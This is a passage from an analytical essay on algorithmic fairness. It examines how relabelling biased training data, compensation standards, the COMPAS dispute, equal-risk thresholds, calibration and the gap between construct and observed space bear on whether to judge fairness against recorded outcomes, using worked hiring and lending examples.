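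The best reply is that using the recorded labels is also a choice of correction function, $f_c(y) = y$. A firm that trains on its old decisions reduces a social question to a yes or no just as much as a firm that corrects them, and it adopts its former managers' judgement without having to defend it. A firm that writes down a correction at least has to state which labels are wrong and by what standard, so other people can dispute it. Selbst and colleagues leave room for such corrections, since they do not reject mathematical definitions altogether and ask designers to keep value judgements visible so that others can rebuild a system when its social setting changes. They also advise designers to model at least one social element, which the firm could do by comparing the fair labels with the manager's final choices as well as with the model's recommendations.

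The reply does not answer the whole objection, because no set of labels can show why an employer dismissed someone or whether reoffending should determine a sentence. A model can therefore match the fair labels and still be part of an unfair system. This is not a reason to prefer the recorded labels, which omit the same things.

### Faults in the formalism

Several parts of Saravanakumar's mathematics do not work as written, and some are easier to repair than others.

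Saravanakumar swaps the formulas for two of the tests, giving $Y \perp G \mid \hat{Y}$ for equalized odds and $\hat{Y} \perp G \mid Y$ for predictive parity. Hutchinson and Mitchell state both formulas correctly, although one of their lists calls equalized odds "sufficiency", the usual name for predictive parity. Saravanakumar's error matters little because the verbal definitions and causal diagrams use the correct versions.

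The formula for the switch is a more serious problem. Saravanakumar sets the switch, $C$, to $G \oplus U$, where $U$ is a random 0 or 1. The symbol $\oplus$ normally means "exclusive or", so $C$ is 1 when exactly one of $G$ and $U$ is 1. Under that reading, a developer who raises one group's chance of coming under the fairness rule lowers the other group's chance by the same amount. If 29% of B come under the rule, so do 71% of A, although Saravanakumar saw no need to interfere with the advantaged group. Giving each group its own probability would solve this.

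Saravanakumar also claims that when the fairness rule decides a prediction, that prediction is independent of the group, or $\hat{Y} \perp G \mid (C = 0)$. But the rule's only input is the group. If it selects people from B and rejects people from A, group membership determines the prediction. When the rule applies to people from both groups, the claim holds only if the rule gives everyone the same answer. The loosened version of equalized odds, $\hat{Y} \perp G \mid Y, C$, has the same defect.

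Even a constant rule would not make the model pass the ordinary tests. In the example above, the rule "select" applies to two sevenths of B and to nobody in A. The model then meets both of Saravanakumar's conditions, because only members of B have $C = 0$. But an auditor who checks equalized odds without separating people by $C$ would still find false positive rates of 0% for A and 29% for B, measured against the recorded labels.

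Another fault is that the classifier needs the recorded label, $Y$, as input, and new applicants don't have one. The developer could replace $Y$ with the output of an ordinary model, but chance would then decide which of the applicants that model rejects are accepted. The developer could also use the switch only to change the training labels, then train a model on them. This second option fits the formula for $f_{\text{fair}}$ better.

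Neither version of the correction uses a person's features. Both use the fact that someone belongs to B and was refused, but neither includes any information about whether the refusal was wrong.

### What random corrections do in story 1

B has 70 recorded refusals in story 1. The firm was wrong about 20 of these people and right about 50. To equalise the groups' rates, a developer flips 20 of the 70 refusals at random. On average, the number of wronged people this reaches is

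$$20 \times \frac{20}{70} \approx 5.7$$

or about 6. The other 14 flips go to unqualified people, while 14 qualified people keep their refusals. That makes about 28 or 29 wrong labels among the 200 applicants, so about 86% of the labels are right. With no correction, 20 labels were wrong and 90% were right. The correction achieves demographic parity and makes the labels worse.

Only two in seven of B's refusals were wrongful, so flipping one at random is more likely to create an error than to remove one. Random flips improve the labels only when more than half of a group's refusals are wrongful.

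However, less accurate labels do not always produce a worse model. As the previous section explained, training already undoes random refusals in story 1 if the features show exactly who is qualified. The flips raise the share of positive labels from 60% to about 71% among B's qualified applicants, and from 0% to 29% among its unqualified ones. The model selects B's 50 qualified people with or without this correction.

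Flipping labels would have helped if the firm had been more prejudiced. Suppose the firm had refused 30 of B's 50 qualified people at random, and the developer had then flipped 30 of B's 80 refusals at random. The share of correct labels would fall from 85% to about 81%. But the share of B's qualified people with a positive label would rise from 40% to about 63%, while the share for B's unqualified people would rise only to about 38%. A model trained on the original labels would reject everyone in B, while a model trained on the labels after flipping would select all of B's qualified people and none of its unqualified people.

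Flipping labels at random gives both groups equal rates of positive labels, but it cannot stop a model from copying the firm's prejudice where that prejudice followed a pattern. In the earlier example, 29% of the 20 wronged people in one postcode have a positive label after the flips, the same share as among the unqualified, so the model still rejects all 20.

### Choosing whom to relabel

Kamiran and Calders had already proposed a more selective correction, which they call massaging. They measure discrimination as the advantaged group's rate of positive labels minus the disadvantaged group's rate, a difference also known as the Calders–Verwer score. It is 20 percentage points in the firm's record. Massaging reduces it to zero as follows:

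1. Train a model on the recorded data to score each person's chance of a positive label.
2. List the refused members of the disadvantaged group, starting with the highest score, and the accepted members of the advantaged group, starting with the lowest.
3. Change the labels of the first $M$ people on each list, so that $M$ people gain a positive label and $M$ people lose one.
4. Train the final model on the new labels.

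The number of pairs whose labels are exchanged is the discrimination score times the sizes of the two groups, divided by the total number of people. In Kamiran and Calders's example, a firm accepted four of five male job applicants and two of five female applicants, so one pair is enough. The method exchanges the labels of the refused woman with the highest score, 40%, and the accepted man with the lowest, 69%.

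For the hiring firm, the formula gives

$$M = \frac{0.2 \times 100 \times 100}{200} = 10$$

and each group ends with 40 positive labels. Suppose again that the features reveal who is qualified and that the scoring model also receives the group. If the firm's wrongful refusals were random, the wronged people score 60% and the unqualified 0%, so all ten promotions go to people who deserve them. But everyone the firm hired from A was qualified too, and ten of them now have a wrong label. If the refusals followed postcodes, the wronged people score 0% like the unqualified, and massaging can do no better than chance in choosing between them.

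| Change to the labels in story 1 | Positive labels, A and B | Wronged people reached, of 20 | Labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 and 30 | 0 | 90% |
| 20 random flips in B | 50 and 50 | about 6 | 86% |
| Massaging, random refusals | 40 and 40 | 10 | 90% |
| Massaging, refusals by postcode | 40 and 40 | about 3 | 83% |
| 20 highest-ranked flips in B, random refusals | 50 and 50 | 20 | 100% |

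The last row uses Kamiran and Calders's ranking but removes no positive labels from A. They include demotions to keep the total number of positive labels fixed, because a bank has a limited number of loans and a university a limited number of places. If the firm's only mistake was to refuse people from B, keeping the total fixed creates new errors in A.

Using a ranking to choose which labels to flip therefore works better than flipping at random when the people wronged by the firm's errors still score higher than the unqualified. It cannot find the wronged people if the prejudice is built into the scores. Simpler scoring models might do better in the postcode case, because they may give some credit for qualifications even there, but a developer could not confirm this from the recorded labels. According to guidance from the Alan Turing Institute, anyone who relabels data likewise needs correct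 labels or expert knowledge to tell genuine outcomes from discriminatory ones, and otherwise risks adding new biases. Other methods change the weights of cases instead of their labels, or treat the fair label as unknown and infer it.

Kamiran and Calders do not claim to recover the fair labels. They change the labels of people near the borderline mainly because this should reduce accuracy least, and they measure accuracy on unmodified test data. They concede that this measure is debatable when the labels come from a biased process. They argue that any other measure would need assumptions about which people have the wrong label, and would then favour whichever method made the same assumptions. In story 1, their measure would penalise a model for selecting the 20 people whom the firm wronged.

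### Repairing errors and compensating for them

Saravanakumar's probability of switching has to represent both how unfair the data are and how far the developer wants to depart from them. The unfairness is partly a question of fact, such as how many qualified people the firm refused, but the developer chooses how far to depart. Because one number covers both, nobody can tell from it whether the developer is correcting the record or pursuing another aim, as the European court did with insurance.

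The psychologist Richard Darlington had kept these matters apart in 1971. In his model, as Cole explains it in *Bias in Selection*, a college that sees special value in admitting members of a minority first decides how much difference in later performance it would accept for that purpose, an amount called $k$. It then selects applicants on $Y - kC$, where $Y$ is the measure of performance and $C$ is 0 for minority applicants and 1 for everyone else. If $k$ is 0.2 grade points, a minority applicant with a predicted average of 3.0 ranks level with another applicant at 3.2. The college does not have to pretend that the two will earn the same grades, and critics can argue about $k$ directly. But the model assumes that $Y$ measures performance accurately. If prejudiced teachers gave the grades, $k$ would again have to cover both the error in the grades and the value the college places on admitting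 minority applicants.

Mehrabi, Huang and Morstatter (2020), in *Statistical Equity*, propose a standard that compensates a group for its past treatment. They add each group's past rate of positive labels to its rate of positive predictions and require the totals to be equal:

$$P(\hat{Y} \mid G = \text{A}) + P(Y \mid G = \text{A}) = P(\hat{Y} \mid G = \text{B}) + P(Y \mid G = \text{B})$$

The firm selected 50% of applicants from A and 30% from B in the past, so its next model would have to select B at a rate 20 points higher than A. With 80 places and 100 new applicants from each group, it would select 30 people from A and 50 from B. If each group again has 50 qualified applicants, the firm has to refuse 20 qualified people from A, and the people from B who benefit are not the ones it refused before. Under this formula, a person's correct label depends on how the firm treated other members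 of the group. It also treats the whole past gap as bias. Under story 3, B had only 30 qualified people for a reason nobody thinks unjust, so there was no past wrong to correct, but the firm would still hire 20 unqualified people from B.

Mehrabi and colleagues tested the standard on the Compas and Adult data, with sex as the protected attribute. They trained models on a weighted mixture of this standard and the usual loss. With equal weights, accuracy against the recorded labels fell from 84.8% to 82.0% on Adult and from 66.8% to 65.2% on Compas. The gap between men and women, counting past and predicted outcomes together, shrank by 2.6 and 4.8 percentage points, about twice as much as when the goal was demographic parity.

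They also asked 150 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour platform, to choose between compensation and equal shares:

| Scenario | Preferred compensation | Preferred equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Two pictures illustrating the general ideas | 134 | 16 |
| School loans, considering past scholarships | 115 | 35 |
| Subsidised housing, considering its past distribution by race | 59 | 91 |
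| College admission, considering whether applicants are the first in their family to attend | 44 | 106 |

Most respondents liked compensation as a general idea and for school loans, but not for housing or college admission. The scenarios differ both in what people receive and in the reason for compensating them, so we cannot tell from the answers which difference mattered. The respondents were also a small group of online workers, who cannot represent a whole society. Still, a developer who took their answers as society's notion of the correct outcome would need different correction functions for loans and for housing, and in each case would overrule more than a fifth of respondents.

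## The case for measuring fairness against recorded outcomes

Mehrabi and colleagues' respondents disagreed about when compensation is fair, which is a problem for anyone who relies on fair labels. Some researchers would rather compare predictions with what people went on to do. They defend records of outcomes, such as repaid loans, more strongly than records of decisions. Many people think a bank should look at who repaid, but hardly anyone argues that a firm's old hiring decisions prove who deserved a job.

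### Labels that outsiders can check

An auditor can compare a model's predictions with recorded outcomes without knowing how the model works. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden counts this among the attractions of statistical tests, because many models are trade secrets or too opaque to inspect.

Fair labels can lack this independence. A company could write its own correction function and set each person's fair label equal to the model's prediction. The model would then make no errors in any group, so it would pass equalized odds and predictive parity no matter how badly it treated people.

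A real company would be subtler. The equal-selection model from the hiring example picks 50 people from each group, including 20 from B whom the record lists as refused. If the company declares that those 20 were qualified, the model passes every test. The declaration is true in story 1 and false in story 3, but the auditor receives the same corrected labels in both.

Companies can manipulate records too, for instance by choosing which outcome to record and how long to follow people. A firm that checks a hiring model against its own hiring decisions controls both the predictions and the outcomes that an auditor compares. The argument therefore works best when someone other than the model's owner records the outcome, as a court does when a defendant misses a hearing. The main risk is that an interested party can adjust the labels after seeing the predictions, so the argument is weaker against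 a correction function that an independent body publishes before anyone trains the model.

### What both sides of the COMPAS dispute counted

The dispute over COMPAS shows how a shared record of outcomes lets people check a system for bias. COMPAS scores defendants' risk of reoffending from a questionnaire about matters such as earlier arrests, work, housing and drug use, but not race. American courts have used it in decisions on bail, sentencing and parole. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that it was biased against Black defendants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. White defendants more often received a low-risk label and then reoffended.

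Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that these were the wrong rates to compare. Similar shares of Black and white defendants labeled high-risk reoffended, and the same was true of those labeled low-risk. Other researchers added that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended about equally often.

In effect, ProPublica applied equalized odds and Northpointe applied predictive parity. Both counted a person as having reoffended if police had arrested them again. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, note that all the error rates in the dispute come from one table of predictions and outcomes. Each side could therefore check the other's arithmetic, but they could not settle which test mattered, and COMPAS could not pass both because of the conflict described earlier.

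People often use equalized odds to challenge an institution, which can hide how much the test depends on that institution's records. Kleinberg and colleagues explain the moral idea behind it, which is that people who will not reoffend have done nothing to warrant higher scores in one group than in the other. But this complaint assumes that the record shows who did not reoffend. In ProPublica's analysis, a defendant scored as high risk who committed an undetected crime counts as a false positive, just like one who committed none. Equalized odds, Hardt and colleagues' test, therefore requires as much trust in the label as the company's test does.

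### Treating equally risky people alike

Corbett-Davies and Goel reject both sides' tests. They argue that a decision-maker should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then apply the same cut-off to everyone. Let $r$ be the chance that a defendant will commit a violent crime if released, $b$ the value of preventing such a crime, and $c$ the cost of detaining someone. Detention brings an average benefit of $rb$ and costs $c$, so it is worthwhile when

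$$r \geq \frac{c}{b}$$

If a society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, the cut-off is 25%.

Applying the same risk cut-off to two groups usually produces different error rates. Suppose that every defendant has a risk of either 10% or 40%. In one group of 100 defendants, 20 have the higher risk, and in another group of 100, 40 do. A court with a 25% cut-off detains everyone with the higher risk. In the first group, it detains 12 of the 84 people who would not have committed a crime, or 14%. In the second, it detains 24 of 78, or 31%. The error rates differ even though the court treats people with the same risk alike.

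Economists call this problem *infra-marginality*. Whether a court applies the same standard to everyone depends on how it treats people at the margin, close to the cut-off. Error rates also depend on how many people are far above or below the cut-off.

Corbett-Davies and Goel illustrate the harm of equalising error rates with data from Broward County, Florida, where police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. Starting from a 25% risk cut-off, the least harmful way to equalise false positive rates is to use 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (One sentence in the paper swaps these figures, but its conclusion that white defendants would face too strict a standard fits only this order.) The court would detain white defendants whom it should release. It would also release some high-risk Black defendants, and since most victims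 of violent crime know the offender, much of the harm would fall on Black communities.

A false positive rate can also improve for bad reasons:

- Corbett-Davies and Goel deliberately blurred the risk estimates for Black defendants by averaging low-risk and high-risk people together. The groups' false positive rates became equal only when the AUC for Black defendants had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than guessing.
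- Suppose prosecutors start to charge many more Black people with minor drug offences, and courts release them before trial because they are unlikely to be violent. The false positive rate for Black defendants falls, since the court now releases more people who would not commit a violent crime. The change has nonetheless harmed Black people.

Treating equal risks alike may require a model to use a protected attribute. In Broward County, fewer than half of the women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five. A judge who ignored sex would detain women who posed less risk than some of the men the judge released. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women for this reason.

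### What the defenders concede about labels

This argument assumes that the risk estimates are right. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge this, and they call label bias perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning. If policing inflates one group's arrests, applying the same cut-off to everyone's estimated risk holds the groups to different levels of real risk, and the calculation for Broward County could give a different result.

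They have no general solution to biased labels, but they advise choosing outcomes that are less open to bias, such as arrests for violent crime instead of drug offences. Errors in the features are easier to deal with. If police arrest Black drug sellers more often than white ones, a past drug arrest is weaker evidence of a Black defendant's conduct. A model that receives race can learn to give that arrest less weight, but only if it is trained on accurate labels.

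Their example of an accurate label is default on a loan, where they say the measured outcome is exactly the event of interest. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, discuss an example from the researcher Reuben Binns that casts doubt on this. In it, lenders are more lenient with men than with women about late payments, so a man and a woman who manage money equally well would have different credit histories. The record of missed payments would be correct, but it would partly measure the lender's leniency.

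Accurate labels do not guarantee fair decisions either. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to refuse Black applicants, so it bases its risk scores on postcodes alone. If Black and white residents of the same postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated. But the bank can still turn away creditworthy Black applicants who live in poorer areas by ignoring their incomes and credit histories. Someone who checks predictions against recorded outcomes also has to ask what information the developer left out.

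### Which tests fairness could require

Hedden asks whether a prediction must pass any statistical test to be fair. After listing eleven candidates, including calibration within groups, equal false positive rates and demographic parity, Hedden looks for a plainly fair prediction that fails them.

In Hedden's example, each person receives a random weighted coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads. Each person is then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm uses the coin's label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 50%. It ignores the rooms, and no other method would predict better.

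| | First room | Second room |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| People whose coins land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Share with a prediction of heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Share of heads predictions that are right | 75% | 60% |

The algorithm fails ten of the eleven tests, even though the base rates are equal. It passes only calibration within groups, because a score of 60% means a 60% chance of heads in either room. Hedden concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness, though failing one may still be evidence that something is wrong. Calibration might be necessary, since without it the same score would mean different risks in different groups. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) adds that without calibration, a decision-maker who can see people's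 groups would have an incentive to treat people with the same score differently depending on their group.

In a published reply, *People are not coins*, Viganò, Heitz and colleagues (2022) object that the label on a coin describes that coin alone, whereas most predictions about people rest on data about other, similar people. Fairness may therefore require loan predictions to pass a test that fair coin predictions can fail. Hedden partly anticipates this by imagining real people sent to the two rooms at random and scored by any perfectly calibrated model. Such a model could fail the same ten tests without being unfair to anyone because of their room.

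But rooms chosen at random have no influence on anyone's life, while race and sex do. Hedden accepts that difference and answers that one counterexample is enough to show that a test is not always necessary. That is logically correct, but it leaves open whether fairness requires equal error rates between groups with a history of oppression.

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, criticizes calibration on the grounds that a person belongs to many groups, and a score can be calibrated for some of them but not for others. Suppose that 30% of Black defendants and 30% of white defendants with a certain score reoffend, but only 15% of the women with that score do. A Black woman's score then seems to mean a 30% risk if the judge considers her race and a 15% risk if the judge considers her sex. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group, because the people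 an imperfect predictor gets wrong are themselves a group. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) argues that a lack of calibration is unfair in some cases but not in others.

Hedden's argument does not show that fairness should be judged against the record, because everyone in the example can see how the coins land. Suppose a clerk records two of the six heads among the second room's 60% coins as tails. Against the clerk's record, the fair algorithm is no longer calibrated, because only 40% of the people it scored at 60% are recorded as getting heads. An algorithm that gave those people a score of 40% would pass. A fair algorithm can therefore fail calibration, the test that survives Hedden's argument, when the labels are wrong.

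### How more lending can lower credit scores

The second argument for recorded outcomes is that ignoring them can hurt the people a fairness rule is meant to help. A lender that relies on fair labels might approve an applicant who would have repaid the loan in a just society but who defaults in this one.

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) made this argument precise in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. In their model, a borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after default. They study how a lending rule changes a group's average score after one round of loans. They describe the group as improving if the average rises, stagnating if it stays the same, and declining if it falls.

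Suppose a repaid loan raises a score by 75 points and a default lowers it by 150. For a borrower who repays with probability $p$, the expected change is

$$75p - 150(1-p) = 225p - 150$$

This is positive when $p$ is above two thirds. But a bank with the four-to-one losses in the earlier lending example lends only when $p$ is above 80%. It therefore refuses people with $p$ between two thirds and 80%, even though a loan would probably raise their scores.

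Suppose that group B has 20 applicants with a 90% chance of repaying, 20 with a 70% chance and 60 with a 40% chance. Without a fairness rule, the bank lends only to the 20 with a 90% chance. A fairness rule may require it to lend to more applicants, starting with those most likely to repay.

| Loans to B's 100 applicants | Average change in B's scores | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20, the bank's own choice | +10.5 points | Improvement |
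| 40 | +12 points | More improvement |
| 50 | +6 points | Less improvement than without the rule |
| 60 | 0 | Stagnation |
| 70 | −6 points | Decline |

Under demographic parity, the effect on group B depends on the share of group A that receives loans. B gains if the bank lends to 40% of A and has to match that rate, but loses if the bank lends to 70% of A. Requiring equal true positive rates can also harm B. On average, 56 of B's 100 applicants would repay. If the bank lends to 60 of the 100, it lends to 40 of those 56, a true positive rate of 71%. If the rule requires a higher rate, B's average score falls.

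Liu, Dean and colleagues proved that both constraints can lead to improvement, stagnation or decline. In their model, a bank that maximises profit without a constraint does not cause decline as long as the bank loses relatively more from a default than the borrower does, as is the case here. The harm comes from lending too much, so whether a constraint is good or bad for B depends on how much lending it leads to.

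One result of the model also supports critics of the record: fairness constraints help under a wider range of conditions if the bank's data understate how creditworthy B is. In the example, suppose that B's 60 weakest applicants really have a 70% chance of repaying. Each extra loan then raises the borrower's score by 7.5 points on average instead of lowering it by 60. The warning about harmful loans therefore depends on how accurate the estimated chances of repayment are.

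The model has two further limits. It measures a group's welfare by its average credit score, although a loan can also help someone to start a business or keep a home, and it covers only one round of decisions. Hu and Chen (2018), whose work Corbett-Davies and Goel describe, modelled a labour market in which separate hiring standards encourage an underrepresented group to invest in education and training, so that in the long run the groups no longer need separate standards. Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, followed two groups over many rounds and found that the same constraint can narrow or widen the gap between them, depending partly on how people's qualifications change after they are accepted or refused. Predicting these effects requires knowing what happens to borrowers, which is a reason to keep recording outcomes accurately.

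### Separating predictions from policy

Defenders of recorded outcomes can still reject the decision a prediction suggests. Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend separating the estimate of risk from the decision about how to act on it. A model may correctly estimate that a defendant has a 20% chance of committing a violent crime, but a court still has to decide whether that justifies detention or whether offering help would be better. The court might also decide that detaining a single parent does more harm than detaining someone without children, and set a higher risk threshold for detaining single parents.

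Darlington's college, in the previous section, followed the same principle by stating its preference for minority applicants separately from its estimate of their grades. Relabelling can lead to the same decisions as openly setting a different cut-off. But if a firm changes the labels, people who later use the data may mistake its policy for a fact about the applicants.

The separation can also produce better policies. In a longer version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) consider a college that wants both well-prepared students and a diverse class. They prove that several popular fairness criteria almost always leave such a college with a class that is both less prepared and less diverse than one it could have admitted by pursuing the two aims directly.

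Hedden compares the problem to charging drivers for using busy roads. The charge reduces traffic but burdens poorer drivers most. It may be better to cut poorer people's taxes than to exempt them from the charge. In the same way, a government could leave an accurate predictor unchanged and address injustice through criminal justice reform, reparations or different cut-offs.

This advice is hard to follow when nobody has the power to enact the separate policy. Hedden acknowledges that a company selling a risk score cannot change the tax system and that voters may reject reparations. The law may also prevent such a policy. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that in 2023 the US Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions, so a college that states a racial preference openly, as the argument asks, may be unable to apply it for that reason. If the separate policy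 is never enacted, disadvantaged people get the accurate prediction without the remedy. Hedden accepts that in some such cases decision-makers have good reason to modify or abandon a predictor that is fair in itself.

### Accurate records of unjust differences

Story 2 is the hardest case for those who defend measuring fairness against recorded labels. Unequal schooling left group B with 30 qualified applicants and group A with 50. The labels are accurate, so a model that selects exactly the qualified applicants satisfies equalized odds and predictive parity. That leaves the question of whether the model is fair.

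Hertweck and colleagues separate three things an employer might care about: the potential people are born with, the abilities they have developed, and the measurements of those abilities. Measurement bias makes the measurements misrepresent people's abilities, as in story 1. "Life's bias" is their term for whatever makes people's abilities differ from their potential, as in story 2. The assumption that "what you see is what you get" rules out measurement bias but not life's bias.

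They then argue for demographic parity on moral grounds. It seems unfair to lose a job because of a measurement error, since the applicant is not responsible for the error. But applicants are not responsible for the schools they attended as children either. If an employer should remove the effect of the error, then by the same reasoning it should remove the effect of the schooling. This suggests using demographic parity if, and only if, the groups have equal potential and either measurement bias or unjust life's bias has made them differ.

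The economist John Roemer turned a similar idea into a method for comparing people. He sorts them into types by circumstances they did not choose, such as their parents' income, and measures each person's effort by their rank within their type. By this measure, the applicant ranked 50th in B in story 2 has made as much effort as the one ranked 50th in A. An employer who wants to reward effort and not circumstances would hire the top 50 from each group, although 20 of those from B are not yet qualified.

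Loi, Herlitz and Heidari argue that a decision rule is fair only if people who are equal in the features that justify inequality have the same prospects of benefit or harm, whatever their morally arbitrary traits. People can accept this principle and still disagree about which features justify inequality. If effort does, the principle supports equal hiring rates in story 2. If present ability does, the principle supports equalized odds against the record, which means that qualified people have the same chance of being hired whichever group they belong to, and so do unqualified people.

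People also disagree about which circumstances are unjust. Some philosophers consider a disadvantage unjust if people are not responsible for it and institutions could prevent or redress it. John Rawls's theory of justice allows inequalities that reflect natural talent, as long as social class does not influence them and the worst-off benefit. Hertweck and colleagues also mention the view that parents who read bedtime stories to their children do nothing unjust, even if the children later do better and the custom is more common in some cultures than in others.

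They then reject their own rule with two counterexamples. In the first, a painful disorder would naturally be equally common in all unborn children, but pollution makes it more common in one group, whose members live near factories because of discrimination. A prenatal therapy cures the disorder but has unpleasant side effects. A perfect test would lead doctors to treat more children in that group, which is surely right. To equalise treatment rates, doctors would have to withhold the cure from a child who needs it or give it to one who doesn't, and neither would benefit anyone.

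In the second example, rescuers send drones to find people after a flood. A drone is more likely to save someone in the crowded city than in the suburbs, so a system that maximises rescues leaves people in the suburbs with a tenth of the city's chance of survival. One group lives mostly in the suburbs because of mild preferences, not injustice. Fairness still seems to require more equal chances, even if fewer people survive overall. Hertweck and colleagues admit that this example is less decisive, but the first is enough to show that an unjust cause does not always call for equal rates.

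Someone without the disorder is better off without the therapy, but a job applicant whom poor schools held back usually still wants the job, and so has a complaint that no one in the medical example has. The complaint is not conclusive, because a job beyond someone's present skills can harm them too, as Hertweck and colleagues note about demanding universities.

Someone who favors measuring fairness against recorded outcomes can reply that governments should repair the schools, and that one employer's selection model is the wrong way to make up for bad schooling. Repairing the schools would help children who are there now, but not the adults who are applying for jobs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Deborah Hellman's argument that people have a moral reason not to carry an earlier injustice into a new area of someone's life. An employer who rejects people because of what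 bad schools did to them carries that injustice into their working lives, even if its data are accurate. Hellman accepts that other reasons can outweigh this one, and a hospital hiring surgeons would have such a reason.

The defender can also agree to hire 50 people from B and still refuse to change their labels. An employer that keeps the original labels knows which 20 of its new recruits need training before they can do the work. If it relabels all 50 as qualified, on the grounds that they would have been qualified with equal schooling, it can no longer tell from its data whom to train.

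## The view that the record is a faulty measurement of the right target

Correcting the 20 wrongful refusals in story 1 would make the data more accurate, whereas relabelling the applicants in story 2 would replace true statements about their skills with false ones. Some researchers start from cases like story 1. They see a record of hires or arrests as an attempt to measure something that nobody can observe directly, so they think a developer who corrects the record is repairing the measurement rather than distorting the truth for the sake of fairness.

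Even a measurement as simple as height can need a different correction for each group. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) cite research on dating websites, where both men and women overstated their height, but men did so more often and by a larger amount. An analyst who subtracts more from men's figures than from women's treats the sexes differently and gets closer to their real heights.

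### Construct space and observed space

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, gave this idea a mathematical form. They describe a decision with three spaces, each a collection of points with a distance between every pair:

- The *construct space* contains people as they really are in the respects that ought to drive the decision. Two people are close if they are similar for the purpose at hand.
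- The *observed space* contains the same people as the data describe them.
- The *decision space* contains the possible outcomes, such as admission and refusal, or a predicted grade.

A college might want to admit applicants with grit, meaning perseverance towards a goal. Grit belongs to the construct space, and an applicant's score on a questionnaire about grit belongs to the observed space. The college would like a rule that admits applicants based on their grit, but it can only build one based on their questionnaire scores. Similarly, a crime-prediction tool may use a family history of crime as a proxy for a person's own propensity to commit crime, and an employer may use years of experience as a proxy for knowledge of the job.

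These examples concern features, but the model also applies to labels. Being qualified is the target, or construct, and the firm's decision to hire someone is the observation.

Friedler and colleagues call measurement error *structural bias* when it distorts the distances between groups much more than the distances within them. They cite research suggesting that verbal questions on the SAT, an American college admission test, work differently for African-American candidates, which casts doubt on the scores as a measure of those candidates' ability.

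### Two assumptions and two readings

Because nobody can inspect the construct space, a decision-maker has to assume something about it. Friedler and colleagues name two possible assumptions. "What you see is what you get" means that measurement barely changes the distance between any two people. "We're all equal" means that the groups have almost the same distribution in the construct space. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, give simpler versions for labels. With $T$ for the target, $Y$ for the recorded label and $G$ for the group, they are

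$$\text{what you see is what you get: } T = Y \qquad\qquad \text{we're all equal: } T \perp G$$

The first formula relates the target to the record, while the second concerns only the target. Both can be true only if the record shows equal base rates. The hiring firm's record shows 50% for A and 30% for B, so at least one formula is false there. Both may be false, since a record can exaggerate a real difference.

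Friedler and colleagues allow two readings of "we're all equal". On the factual reading, the groups are alike on the target, so a large gap in the data must come from measurement. On the as-if reading, the groups may differ, but the decision-maker should treat them as equal because the difference comes from things outside people's control, such as the quality of the local school. They use one axiom for both readings because the mathematics is the same.

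The factual reading fits story 1, where each group has 50 qualified people. The as-if reading fits story 2, where unequal schooling left B with 30. Under either reading, the firm would hire 50 people from each group, but an accurate work trial of all 200 applicants could refute only the factual reading. In story 1, 50 people from each group would pass, as the factual reading predicts. In story 2, 50 from A and 30 from B would pass. That result would refute the factual reading but not the as-if reading, because people who hold the as-if reading don't claim that the groups have equal skills today. People who defend equal hiring rates by saying that the groups are equal should therefore say whether they are predicting the result of such a trial or making a moral demand that no trial could refute.

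### Why no single method suits both assumptions

Friedler and colleagues call a decision rule fair if people who are close in the construct space receive similar decisions. They call it non-discriminatory if the mapping from the construct space to decisions does not distort distances between groups far more than distances within groups.

An *individual fairness mechanism* gives similar decisions to people with similar data. It is fair if "what you see is what you get", meaning that the data closely match the real differences between people. The errors from measurement and from the mechanism are then both small, and they add up to a small total. If measurement changes the distance between two people by at most 0.01, and the mechanism changes it by at most 0.02, the distance between their decisions is within 0.03 of the real distance between them.

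A *group fairness mechanism* gives every group nearly the same distribution of decisions. If we're all equal, meaning that the groups are close together in the construct space, the mechanism is non-discriminatory because it also keeps them close together in the decision space. This holds no matter how badly the data distort the groups.

Each mechanism fails if the other's assumption about the data is true. When the data are accurate and the groups differ, a group fairness mechanism treats some people worse than less able members of the other group. An individual fairness mechanism reproduces the exaggeration in its decisions if the data overstate a gap. The firm faces this problem in choosing between its copying model and its equal-selection model.

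The guarantee for individuals holds for scores but not for yes-or-no decisions. Any rule that hires some people and refuses others has a cut-off, and if applicants vary continuously, two almost identical people will fall on opposite sides of it. Friedler and colleagues prove that such a rule cannot be fair in their sense, even with accurate data. The guarantee for groups holds only if the groups are equal, and biased data do not show that they are. If B had 40 qualified people and the firm recorded 30, copying the record would select too few people from B, and equal selection would select too many.

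### When part of the gap is real

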